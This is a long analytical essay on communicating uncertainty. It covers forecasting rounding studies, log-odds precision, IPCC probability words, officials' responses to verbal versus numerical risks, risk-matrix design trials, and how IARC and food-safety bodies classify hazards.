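These comparisons between analysts can't show who is right, but experiments can for part of the problem. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes an exercise from 2021 to 2024 in which 21 groups modelled the spread of ammonia, using data from releases in field trials. Researchers can't test estimates of how often a large tank ruptures in the same way. If 1,000 similar tanks ran for 30 years, the expected number of ruptures would be three at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 per tank, and 0.03 at 1 in a million. A record with no ruptures would be evidence against the higher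 estimate, under which such a record has only a 5% chance, but it could hardly distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million. The true frequency could also lie outside the range of all the teams' estimates, so treating that range as firm bounds means relying on the assumptions the teams share.

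## Forecasting records rounded after the event

Political forecasts are easier to check than estimates of tank ruptures, because many concern elections, wars or economic figures whose results are known within months. Researchers can take a record of such forecasts, round the probabilities to match a verbal scale, and score both versions against what happened.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave numerical probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They could revise their forecasts until the question closed.

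### Why rounding tests the digits

Many foreign-policy analysts think world politics is too complex for numerical probabilities, so the extra digits are arbitrary. Friedman and colleagues quote a 2007 US intelligence report that avoided numbers because they would imply "more rigor than we intend".

Rounding can test this claim. If an event has a true chance q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

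q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. Suppose a scale has seven equal bins, each about 14 percentage points wide, and someone's forecasts are spread evenly within one of them. If the differences between these forecasts are only noise and the events happen at the rate given by the bin's midpoint, rounding to the midpoint improves the expected score by (1/7)²/12, or 0.0017. If every forecast is exactly right, rounding worsens the score by the same amount. Removing arbitrary digits should therefore not worsen the score, on average.

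The calculation also shows that the loss can be small even when the digits are perfect. A loss of 0.0017 is only about 1% of the tournament's average score of 0.153.

### What each scale cost

Friedman and colleagues imitated four ways of expressing uncertainty by rounding forecasts into bins. Phrases such as "we judge" imply only that a statement is more likely true than not, which gives two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence give three. Official word lists running from "remote" to "almost certain" give seven. An older version of the list had bins of equal width, while the 2015 version has narrower bins at the ends (0–5% and 95–100%) and wider ones for "unlikely" and "likely".

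They moved each forecast to the midpoint of its bin and compared the scores question by question. Their Brier score averages the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 1, as in the definition given earlier. The original version adds them and runs from 0 to 2, but the percentage losses are the same. The table gives the average increase in the score, followed by the median.

| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, in teams | Superforecasters |
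|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bins, 2015 version | 0.7% / 0.9% | 0.5% / 0.6% | 0.8% / 0.9% | 6.1% / 1.7% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% / 1.2% | 0.5% / 0.2% | 3.3% / 2.4% | 40.4% / 10.2% |
| Three bins | 11.8% / 7.3% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 17.8% / 11.0% | 236% / 54.7% |
| Two bins | 31.4% / 22.1% | 15.0% / 9.9% | 48.6% / 30.1% | 562% / 142% |

*Superforecasters*, the top 2% of performers in a year of the tournament, lost the most accuracy when their forecasts were rounded. A coarse scale therefore discards the most information from the most useful forecasts.

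The largest percentage changes overstate the loss of accuracy. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bins, raises the score to 0.0051, nearly 13 times as high but still very good. A few questions like this can dominate an average of percentage changes, so the medians are a better guide.

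The losses for two and three bins are clear evidence against the claim that the numbers are arbitrary. It is weaker for seven words. With equal bins, the average loss of 1.9% was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss was. The 2015 version produced smaller but more consistent losses.

Readers might not take a word to mean the midpoint of its bin. They might know, for instance, that analysts who write "remote" usually mean something close to zero. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft of the study, therefore also rounded forecasts to the average forecast in each bin. This reduced the losses for most groups but didn't eliminate them.

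### Topic, time and extreme forecasts

The subject of a question made little difference to how many bins it could support. In the draft, which covers 288 questions, two signs of difficulty explained 61% of the variation in the number of bins: how much the forecasts varied and how far their average was from 50%. Adding 24 labels for region and topic explained only another 4%.

Rounding worsened scores more for forecasts made closer to the date a question closed. For forecasts made at least 83 days before closing, rounding to three bins worsened the average score by 6.2%. For forecasts made within 29 days of closing, excluding the easiest ones, the loss was 29.2%. Rounding to seven equal bins caused no statistically detectable loss on the longer-range forecasts for the group as a whole, but superforecasters still lost a median of 5.6%.

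When Friedman and colleagues considered only forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven equal bins, rounding worsened the superforecasters' median score by 32%. It improved the median score for forecasters as a whole by 0.5%, probably because many of them were overconfident. If events that someone rates at 1% happen 10% of the time, rounding those forecasts to 7% reduces the expected penalty from 0.0081 to 0.0009. A coarse scale can therefore reduce the error in an overconfident forecaster's estimates, but it discards useful information when the forecaster can judge small probabilities well.

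### A small penalty and a wrong decision

The Brier score can also make a harmful rounding error look trivial. Suppose a house's true flood probability is 0.01 and an analyst rounds it to 0.07, roughly the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bins. This adds only (0.07 − 0.01)², or 0.0036, to the expected score.

For a possible loss of £1,000,000, however, rounding raises the expected loss from £10,000 to £70,000. The £20,000 flood defence has a threshold of 0.02, so an owner using the rounded figure would buy it, a mistake that costs £10,000 on average. The 2015 scale leads to the same mistake because the midpoint of its lowest bin, 0.025, is also above the threshold. An owner who kept the bin's range of 0 to 0.05 instead of the midpoint would at least see that it included the threshold.

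Reporting 0.56 for a true probability of 0.50 adds the same 0.0036 to the Brier score, but overstates the expected loss by only 12%. The *logarithmic score* distinguishes the two errors better. Its penalty is −ln of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so reporting 0.07 instead of 0.01 adds 0.042 to the expected penalty, while reporting 0.56 instead of 0.50 adds 0.007.

Friedman and colleagues accept that a few percentage points often make no difference to a decision, but argue that across many decisions they will sometimes matter, and that analysts can't always know in advance when. Numbers also make gradual changes easier to track. Ten pieces of evidence that each raise a probability by two points would move it from 30% to 50%, but none of them alone would justify changing "unlikely" to "even chance".

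### Measuring precision in log-odds

Bins of equal width can group very different probabilities together. In *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, niplav (2023) points out that with bins of five percentage points, 96% and 99.99999% are as close together as 51% and 54.99999%. Yet the odds rise from 24:1 to about 10,000,000:1 in the first pair and only from 1.04:1 to 1.22:1 in the second. niplav therefore argues for measuring precision in log-odds, where the first gap is far larger.

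niplav's method adds random noise to the log-odds of every forecast and widens the noise until the average logarithmic score is worse by 0.01. A smaller width is meant to indicate more precise forecasts. The widths were 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys, 1.28 for its prediction markets, 1.32 for the website PredictionBook and 1.19 for the website Metaculus. The post calls these units bits, but its worked example uses natural logarithms. A width of 1.50 means that the noise can multiply or divide the odds by up to 2.1, which could turn a forecast of 10% into anything from 5% to 19%.

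The argument for log-odds is sound, but these estimates don't show whether the digits are informative, because they don't depend on what happened. The logarithmic penalty if an event doesn't happen, minus the penalty if it does, is

−ln(1 − p) + ln(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is the log-odds itself. The noise is as likely to raise the log-odds as to lower them by the same amount, so on average it leaves this difference unchanged and costs the same whichever outcome occurs. For example, moving a 10% forecast up or down by 0.75 adds an average of 0.026 to the penalty whether or not the event happens. Reversing every outcome in the Metaculus record would give the same width of 1.19. Noise also costs more near 50%, so the low figure for Metaculus may mean only that its forecasts were less extreme.

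A reader of another copy of the post, *precision of sets of forecasts*, made a related objection. Alice puts the chance of drawing a red marble at 17/52 because she counted the marbles, while Bob gives the same number on a whim. After one draw, any formula based only on the forecast and the outcome gives them the same score. Over many different urns, a test that used the outcomes could tell them apart, but niplav's test could not if they kept giving the same numbers.

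### Objections to rounding as a test

niplav prefers noise because rounding can improve a score by luck. Rounding a 75% forecast to 77% helps if the event happens, and in a small record such accidents can hide the real effect. Rounding everything to 50% also helps a forecaster who does worse than chance. Both objections matter less for a large record of mostly informative forecasts like the tournament's, and the rounding test does at least use the outcomes.

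Interpreting a test that finds no loss is a more serious problem. For each forecaster, Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bins that caused no statistically detectable loss. The average was 11.3 for superforecasters, but the 2015 draft gives only 3.8 for all individuals. Working in a team and an hour of training were each associated with somewhat higher numbers, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

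In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023), Gregory Lewis argues against the kind of reasoning that would conclude that the typical forecaster needs only four categories. Someone torn between 10% and 15%, but leaning towards 10%, might reasonably say 12%. They can't reliably tell 12% from 13%, but rounding to 10% still discards the information that they were considering 15%.

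If 12% is right, rounding it to 10% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. Detecting that loss at the common threshold of two standard errors would take about 4,200 independent forecasts like this one, and the average individual in the draft had answered 93 questions. Many real losses would therefore go undetected, so 3.8 bins is closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on how many levels of probability people can distinguish.

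Lewis would keep the 12% and say how far it might move, for example by adding that five more hours of work would probably shift it by six percentage points. This keeps the estimate separate from the strength of the evidence behind it. Lewis also accepts rough figures when little depends on them.

### Round numbers from people and machines

Tournament forecasters favoured round numbers, although they were free to choose others. About 49% of their forecasts were multiples of 10%, and another 25% were other multiples of 5%.

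Language models also tend to give round numbers. When *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked models for investment advice, between 89% and 97% of the percentages from the GPT-5.4 family were multiples of five. Web search reduced this to between 63% and 69%. These percentages were portfolio shares, not forecasts, but a model that rounded its forecasts in the same way would give coarse probabilities even when asked for exact ones. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, point out that a model might use only a handful of values for probabilities. With only five evenly spaced values, its average rounding error would be at least five percentage points.

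A model's other possible answers can supply some of the missing detail. The system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) averages every probability the model might have given, weighting each by how likely the model was to give it. If the model had a 60% chance of answering 10% and a 40% chance of answering 15%, the result would be 12%, much like the hesitant forecaster's answer.

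Training can also affect which probabilities a model learns to distinguish. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of one model trained on five scoring rules and tested on 965 questions. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648, but the one trained on the logarithmic score was almost as good at 0.1653 and was better calibrated. The study did not test rounding, but its training treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, so a model gained nothing from distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000.

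### From political forecasts to rare hazards

The tournament's forecasts had an average horizon of 76 days, and a judge could determine the outcome of every question, so forecasters could learn from their results. They were also volunteers who gave numbers from the start, so the study doesn't show how accurate they would have been if they had thought in words. It also doesn't cover how readers interpret those words, which is a separate source of error.

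Friedman and colleagues suggest that if numbers are useful in politics, they may be useful in fields with better data, such as medicine. Their argument is plausible for common illnesses, where doctors can compare predictions with many outcomes. It doesn't apply to a chemical plant whose worst accident has never happened, because its analysts get no comparable feedback.

The test also fails for very rare events. Suppose 380 questions each concern an independent event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. There is a 96% chance that none of them will happen, in which case replacing every forecast with zero would improve the score.

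## Experiments on how readers use words, numbers and matrices

A probability word can mislead its reader even when the judgement behind it is sound. In February 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They listed weaknesses in training and supplies but concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". General David Gray, who led the committee that studied the plan, later said its members had expected readers to take this as "not too good". According to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), the new administration saw the evaluation as an endorsement, and President Kennedy let preparations continue. The exiles landed in April, at the Bay of Pigs instead of the original site, and were defeated within days; 114 died and 1,189 were captured.

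The phrase was only part of the problem. The Chiefs had also toned down the committee's doubts because they regarded the operation as the CIA's business, and it was unclear what the "fair chance" depended on. The Chiefs wrote that ultimate success would require a large popular uprising or more troops, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* treats the "fair chance" as applying only if significant local support appeared within two days. If the phrase meant a 50% chance of success with an uprising, and an uprising had a 30% chance of happening, the overall chance of success without extra troops would be only 15%.

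Gray gave this explanation after the invasion had failed, and one case can't show how often readers misunderstand such phrases. Researchers can measure this in experiments by giving many people the same statement in different forms.

### Reading the climate panel's words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, defines its probability words with numerical ranges. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understood these words as intended. They showed 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the authors meant and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit.

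One group saw only the sentences. A second group could look up the IPCC's definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each word, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one. The table shows how the first two groups' ranges compared with the definitions.

| Word and definition | Wholly inside: no table | Wholly inside: table available | Wholly outside: no table | Wholly outside: table available |
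|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 3% | 6% | 32% | 27% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 8% | 16% | 18% | 13% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 9% | 24% | 18% | 16% |
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 5% | 7% | 51% | 52% |

Requiring a reader's range to fall wholly inside the definition is a strict test, since someone who takes "very likely" to mean 85% to 99% fails it. Ranges wholly outside the definition are more worrying. About half the readers gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%, and access to the table made no difference. Estimates consistently erred towards 50%. Most people also reversed the intended order of the terms at least once, so the words didn't reliably convey even a ranking.

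Some of the sentences were hard to follow, such as one stating that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves and heavy rain "will not continue to become more frequent". Budescu and colleagues had changed the probability word in four sentences to balance the set, and three of these contained a double negative like this. However, they found no systematic differences between sentences with the same probability word, so double negatives probably don't explain most of the misreading. The probability word itself may contribute. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the data in *Never Say "Not"* and found that negative wording made people's judgements worse.

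Such a misreading changes a decision only if it moves the probability across the decision threshold. Suppose a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, which makes the threshold 10%. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 20% will buy the precaution, even though the IPCC's whole range for the term is below the threshold. Taking "very likely" to mean 75% doesn't change the decision, because the correct reading is also above 10%. When precautions are cheap compared with the losses they prevent, decisions are therefore changed by misreadings of low-probability words.

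### Printing the range beside the word

Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). They collected almost 11,000 valid responses, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). People in every sample read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Half the design followed the IPCC's current practice of defining the words in a separate table. The other half put the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

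Printing the range brought people's estimates closer to the definitions, helped them distinguish the words more clearly, and reduced the differences between languages. The 2009 experiment had found a similar benefit. A decision-support system that chooses a word from a table can easily print the range from the same table.

Another option is to change the definitions to fit what people already think the words mean. Budescu describes a study that derived new boundaries from American answers and tested them on Australian and British ones. Only about 40% of readings agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were also wider, so those words would convey less about events that are almost certain or almost impossible. Budescu therefore recommends always printing a range and letting authors narrow it when the evidence allows,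 for example "likely (65%–75%)" when the default is 60% to 85%.

If readers get most of the meaning from a numerical range, adding a probability word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants read an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. The forecast gave the probability as a word such as "likely", as a range such as 60%–90%, or as both. Participants estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

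Mandel and Irwin measured agreement by whether the participant's best estimate was inside the official range, how far it was from the midpoint, and how much of the participant's own range was inside the official one. For example, if someone took "likely" to mean 50% to 80%, 20 of those 30 points would be inside the official range of 60%–90%, an overlap of 67%. On all three measures, the range, with or without a word, produced better agreement than the word alone. Adding the word to the range brought no further benefit.

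This result was hard to avoid because the forecast stayed on the screen while people answered, so anyone who had seen "60%–90%" could copy it. The experiment shows that people can read back a printed range but often can't work out the range from a word, even after seeing a table of definitions. It doesn't show whether they would use the range well.

A word can also make a number harder to interpret. Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the risks of a cancer treatment. Some participants saw "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and others saw only the number. Both groups overestimated the risks, but those who saw the word overestimated them by much more and gave more varied answers, likely because "common" suggests something more frequent than 1 in 10. Using a word with a number is therefore safest when the word's ordinary meaning is close to the number, and the number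 alone is better when they conflict.

### Words that recommend

Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. One reason may be that words let them avoid being clearly wrong. If an event described as "possible" doesn't happen, nobody can calculate how bad the forecast was.

Words can also suggest what to do. "There is some chance it will fail" and "it is unlikely to fail" could both describe a 20% chance of failure, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. A manager choosing whether to pay for a repair might respond differently to them, although the expected loss is the same.

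People appear to favour words over numbers when they want to persuade. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran one experiment in which members of the public described the probabilities of abstract events, and another in which academic researchers described findings to policymakers. An incentive to persuade made people 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to choose words over numbers. The academics slanted their words more than their numbers, and the readers were persuaded. Someone who receives an assessment from a person with an interest in the decision therefore has a particular reason to ask for a number. People can slant numbers too, but a number is easier to check against the outcome later.

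### Whether officials approve a mission

Many national-security analysts fear that numerical probabilities make guesses look scientific and encourage leaders to act too soon. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this by asking 208 officials at the US National War College, 199 at Air University and 1,458 people online whether they would support an action. Most of the officials were US military officers of around the rank of colonel.

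In one invented case, Islamic State (ISIS) holds three American aid workers in Syria. In the middle version, the hostages are "likely" to be in a particular compound, and if they are, special forces could "very likely" bring them out alive in a raid. There is an "even chance" that ISIS will wound or kill US soldiers, and the raid is "unlikely" to hurt civilians. If the raid fails, ISIS will "almost certainly" kill the hostages. Half the participants saw percentages instead of these words. All participants rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

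The War College and online groups also considered a drone strike and military aid to a foreign government's local forces. Each case had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version.

| Group | Cases | Change in support when people saw numbers |
|---|---|---|
| War College | All | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| War College | Neutral hostage case | −0.92 |
| Air University | Neutral hostage case | −0.81 |
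| Online | All | −0.45 |
| Online | Neutral hostage case | −0.98 |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that numbers made decision-makers less willing to support risky actions. Among the officials, however, the War College group showed a clear effect in only one of the nine versions. That effect is unlikely to be luck, because the separate Air University group responded in almost the same way to the same case. The War College result alone would be weaker evidence, since nine independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. The study doesn't establish that numbers make officials more cautious about military action in general.

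Numbers also made people more willing to wait for more information, which does not support the fear that numbers lead people to rush. Support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11 at Air University, and by less in the War College and online groups.

One possible reason for the caution is that people can multiply numbers. In the neutral hostage case, the location had a 65% chance of being right and the rescue had an 80% chance of succeeding, so the chance of getting the hostages out was 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. The raid would fail almost half the time, in which case the hostages would probably die. A reader who sees "likely" and "very likely" can easily miss this and think the raid will probably work.

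The numbers may also have described a worse plan than the words did. Friedman and colleagues converted each word to roughly the midpoint of its place on a scale of seven equal steps, so "unlikely" became 35%. But an earlier review they cite found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%. On those readings, the raid described in words had a 59% chance of success and a 16% chance of hurting civilians, while the raid described in numbers had a 52% chance of success and a 35% chance of hurting civilians. Some people may have opposed the numerical version simply because it was riskier. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by first asking each participant what the words meant to them, then using those numbers.

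The experiment also can't show which group decided better, because the cases have no correct answer. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right.

### When people produce the numbers themselves

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues had the War College group and 1,561 people online estimate probabilities. Most questions were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and a few were forecasts. Half the participants answered in percentages and half chose one of seven words. To compare the two formats fairly, the researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same seven values for each question.

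People who used percentages did worse, with average Brier scores 14% higher among the officials and 11% higher online. The gap depends partly on how the researchers converted the words to probabilities. It shrank to 6% and 4% when they used typical readings from the earlier review.

The main cause was overconfidence. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, while the words they chose corresponded to values only 19 points away. Someone choosing from a list may avoid "almost certain" because it sounds too strong, even when they would write 95%.

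Most of the loss came from the weakest estimators. Without the worst-scoring quarter of each sample, the gap fell to 5% for officials and 3% for the online sample. Among people who scored better than the median, the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the forecasting tournament, where rounding helped overconfident people and hurt the best forecasters. The scoring also converted 77% and 82% to the same value, which removed any benefit from distinguishing them. The experiment is therefore evidence that untrained people choose numbers that are too extreme, but not that finer numbers are useless. An organisation could ask for numbers and train people to be less extreme. Friedman and colleagues expect this to work, because an hour of training markedly reduced overconfidence in the tournament.

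### What helps people read a risk matrix

A matrix adds another step, because readers have to combine two categories. The mathematical faults of matrices would matter even if readers made no mistakes, but readers also misjudge the distance between cells. For example, if each row represents a likelihood five times that of the row below, labels of 1 to 5 don't show this.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised trials of several matrix designs, run at Cambridge University's Winton Centre. In the first, 1,426 UK adults each saw one or two flood risks in one of four forms: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph. They answered eight basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, and 18 harder ones that required comparing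 risks.

The harder questions included choices about where to spend money. Suppose a council can cut one flood risk from 20% to 4% a year or another from 4% to 0.8%, and both floods would do the same damage. Each measure moves a risk down one row, so labels of 1 to 5 make them look equal, but the first prevents five times as much expected damage.

The average scores on the harder questions were 7.75 out of 18 for the growing cells, 7.60 for the standard matrix, 7.21 for text and 7.20 for square cells. Only the growing cells led to significantly higher scores than text, and the gain was about half a question.

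The second trial had 1,273 new participants and tested different labels. Some people saw the rows and columns numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told both groups that each step was five times the one before. They also put the explanation of each level either in a separate key or on the axes (or in the sentences, for text). The scores are again out of 18.

| Form | 1–5, separate key | 1–5, built in | 1–625, separate key | 1–625, built in |
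|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 | 7.84 | 10.32 | 10.86 |
| Growing cells | 7.40 | 8.36 | 10.10 | 11.05 |
| Text | 7.23 | 7.09 | 10.91 | 9.19 |

The new labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39. They made it easier to work out how many times more likely one risk was than another, but the improvement remained when Sutherland and colleagues excluded questions about this. With the growing cells, the average was only 0.17 points higher than with the standard matrix, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers given a paragraph of text with the new labels and a separate key averaged 10.91, almost as high as with the best matrix. For one or two risks, choosing good numbers therefore matters much more than drawing a matrix.

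Sutherland and Protopopescu write in their leaflet *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register adopted the growing cells. They report that people got 11 of 18 comparisons right with the redesigned matrix and 7 with an ordinary one. But the redesigned matrix had both the new cells and the new labels, and the second trial shows that the labels account for nearly all of the gain.

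The labels can also mislead readers. The National Risk Register gives numerical ranges for its likelihood levels but only ranks its impact levels. Numbering the impact levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 would imply that each is five times as bad as the one before, which nobody has measured. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that their labels could make an imprecise assessment look more precise than it is. A designer can avoid this by using the new labels only for an axis whose steps have a known ratio.

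### Choices between measures

Sutherland and colleagues also asked people to choose between reducing a flood risk's likelihood by one level and reducing its impact by one level, at the same cost. People chose to reduce impact about 55% of the time, an average of 0.09 on a scale from −1 (always reduce likelihood) to 1 (always reduce impact). The design of the matrix made no detectable difference.

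This preference may be reasonable. If each level on both axes is five times the one below it, the two measures reduce the expected loss equally, and someone who especially fears large losses has a reason to choose the one that reduces the impact.

Sutherland and Protopopescu report that colour in a risk matrix biased people towards moving a risk from one colour to another. Suppose the border between red and yellow is at a probability of 25%. Cutting a risk from 26% to 24% changes its colour, but cutting an equally severe risk from 24% to 6% does not, even though it prevents nine times as much expected loss. People who were good with numbers showed the bias most, so hiring numerate staff may not solve the problem. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out of a matrix meant to inform people rather than persuade them.

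### Practised users and real stakes

Most of these participants were ordinary people who spent a few minutes with an unfamiliar format. Professionals have more practice but can still misread graphs. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes. In the matrix trials, people who already knew risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard one, and the growing cells gave them no detectable advantage. An organisation that changes its matrix should therefore expect to retrain its experienced users.

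The military officials are closer to real decision-makers. More than 95% of those who received the survey answered it, so the results don't come only from people who liked numbers. But the raid was imaginary, so the officials risked nothing by approving it, and they couldn't question the analysts. A real commander could ask what "likely" meant, which might remove much of the difference between words and numbers.

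A stronger test would give practised users a series of decisions with known probabilities and costs, and measure how much money they lost with each format. A user who bought the £20,000 flood defence against a £1,000,000 loss when the true probability was 0.5% would be £15,000 worse off on average than one who went without it. Repeating the decisions would also show whether people learn what a word means from the results.

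Even that test would not cover what happens before an assessment reaches the person who decides. Three weeks after the "fair chance" evaluation, the Joint Chiefs sent officers to inspect the exiles' training camp. According to Bates and Rosenbloom, the officers put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and reported that the invasion would fail without surprise. Together, these judgements imply at most a 15% chance of success. In their next report to Kennedy, the Chiefs wrote that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

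## Which form written rules accept, and what a label triggers

An organisation can make this kind of rewording harder by deciding in advance which words its assessors may use, what evidence each word requires and what should happen next. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC, 2019) has such rules for judging whether something can cause cancer. FAO and WHO's *Microbiological Risk Assessment Guidance for Food* (2021) covers bacteria, viruses and other microbes in food. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies developing AI models can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

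| | Cancer agency | Food guidance | EU AI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label describes | Strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer | Probability and severity of illness | Probability and severity of harm, plus what a model is able to do |
| Accepted form | Words with an order but no numbers | Any form that suits the decision | Any form for the estimate, but measurable tiers for most decisions |
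| What fixes the label | Studies of people, animals and biological mechanisms | Documented data and reasoning | Tests of the model, risk modelling and other information |
| What follows | Governments decide | The official managing the risk decides | The company adds safeguards or holds the model back |

Rules like these are evidence of what organisations permit and promise. Testing whether they improve decisions would require records of what people decided and what happened afterwards.

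### The cancer agency's groups

IARC calls something a *hazard* if it can cause cancer, and uses *risk* for the probability of cancer at a particular level of exposure. It groups agents only by the strength of the evidence that they are hazards, so its ranking can be very different from a ranking by risk. In 2019 the agency changed the title of its reports from the evaluation of "carcinogenic risks" to the identification of "carcinogenic hazards".

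A working group of experts grades the evidence from people, from animals and from *mechanistic* studies, which look at how an agent might cause cancer, for example by damaging DNA. The three grades together determine which group the agent goes in.

| Group | Label | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
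| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve exposed people or human cells |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of these |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else, often because there are too few studies |

Suppose a chemical causes tumours in rats and mice and damages DNA in the laboratory, but nobody has studied exposed people. The chemical belongs in Group 2A if the strong evidence of DNA damage comes from human cells and in Group 2B if it comes from animal cells, although the danger to a person who handles the chemical is the same in both cases.

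IARC states that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance, and that "probably" only signals stronger evidence than "possibly". A decision-maker therefore can't compare either word with a decision threshold. A potent chemical may also stay in a group for weaker evidence because few people have been exposed to it, while a weak one that millions of people eat is easier to study and more likely to reach Group 1.

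Group 3 does not mean that something is safe. In 2015 the agency also had a group for things that were "probably not carcinogenic". The current rules have no such group, but they let the experts add a sentence describing something as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. This distinguishes finding no evidence after study from not knowing. Derek's "nothing to report" does not make that distinction.

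Predictions from chemical structure carry less weight at IARC than in drug regulation. IARC accepts them as supporting evidence, but they typically aren't strong evidence on their own. Under ICH M7, a single alert can be enough to require a company to run a test. The difference is reasonable, because a false alarm under M7 leads to an unnecessary laboratory test, while an IARC classification is a public statement about the cause of a disease.

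### How people misread the label on processed meat

In October 2015 IARC put processed meat, such as bacon and sausages, in Group 1, which also contains tobacco smoke and asbestos. Some people took this to mean that the three were equally dangerous. *Not everything gives you cancer*, from the Australian charity Cancer Council, explains that eating bacon every day does not carry the same risk as smoking a pack of cigarettes a day.

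The size of the risk was available separately. Kurt Straif of IARC told Euronews (2015) that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raised the risk by about 18%, and that the risk was not as strong as that from tobacco. Cancer Council applies the 18% to bowel cancer and gives two slices of bacon as an example of 50 grams.

Even the 18% figure is hard to use without a baseline risk. Suppose 5% of people who eat no processed meat develop bowel cancer during their lives. An 18% increase makes that 5.9%, or nine extra cases for every 1,000 people who eat 50 grams a day. Something that raised the risk of another cancer from 1% to 15% would cause 140 extra cases per 1,000. Both would be in Group 1 if the evidence for each were equally convincing.

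Red meat went into Group 2A because of limited evidence from observational studies and strong mechanistic evidence, according to WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026). The lower group reflects less certainty that red meat causes cancer, but it doesn't show that a steak is less harmful than the same weight of ham.

IARC holds that identifying a hazard should lead to some action, either directly or after a risk assessment. It doesn't recommend specific actions, because governments have different priorities and other information to consider. It also identifies hazards whose risks appear low, partly because exposure may be widespread. For example, a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 would still mean 500 cases among 50 million people.

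Advice can come years after a hazard is classified. In September 2026, nearly 11 years after the classification of red and processed meat, WHO was still developing a guideline on how much of each to eat. The data available at the original assessment did not show whether any amount was safe. Many countries already recommend limiting both, but partly because of heart disease and diabetes, so we can't tell from their advice how much difference the cancer label made.

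### When food-safety guidance accepts words

FAO and WHO accept descriptions of risk in words, scores or numbers, as long as they answer the question the official has to decide. They suggest starting with a qualitative assessment to find out whether a risk deserves more work. If it does, they usually prefer a fully quantitative assessment, provided there are enough data, time and expertise. They recommend scores mainly for ranking risks and comparing ways to reduce them.

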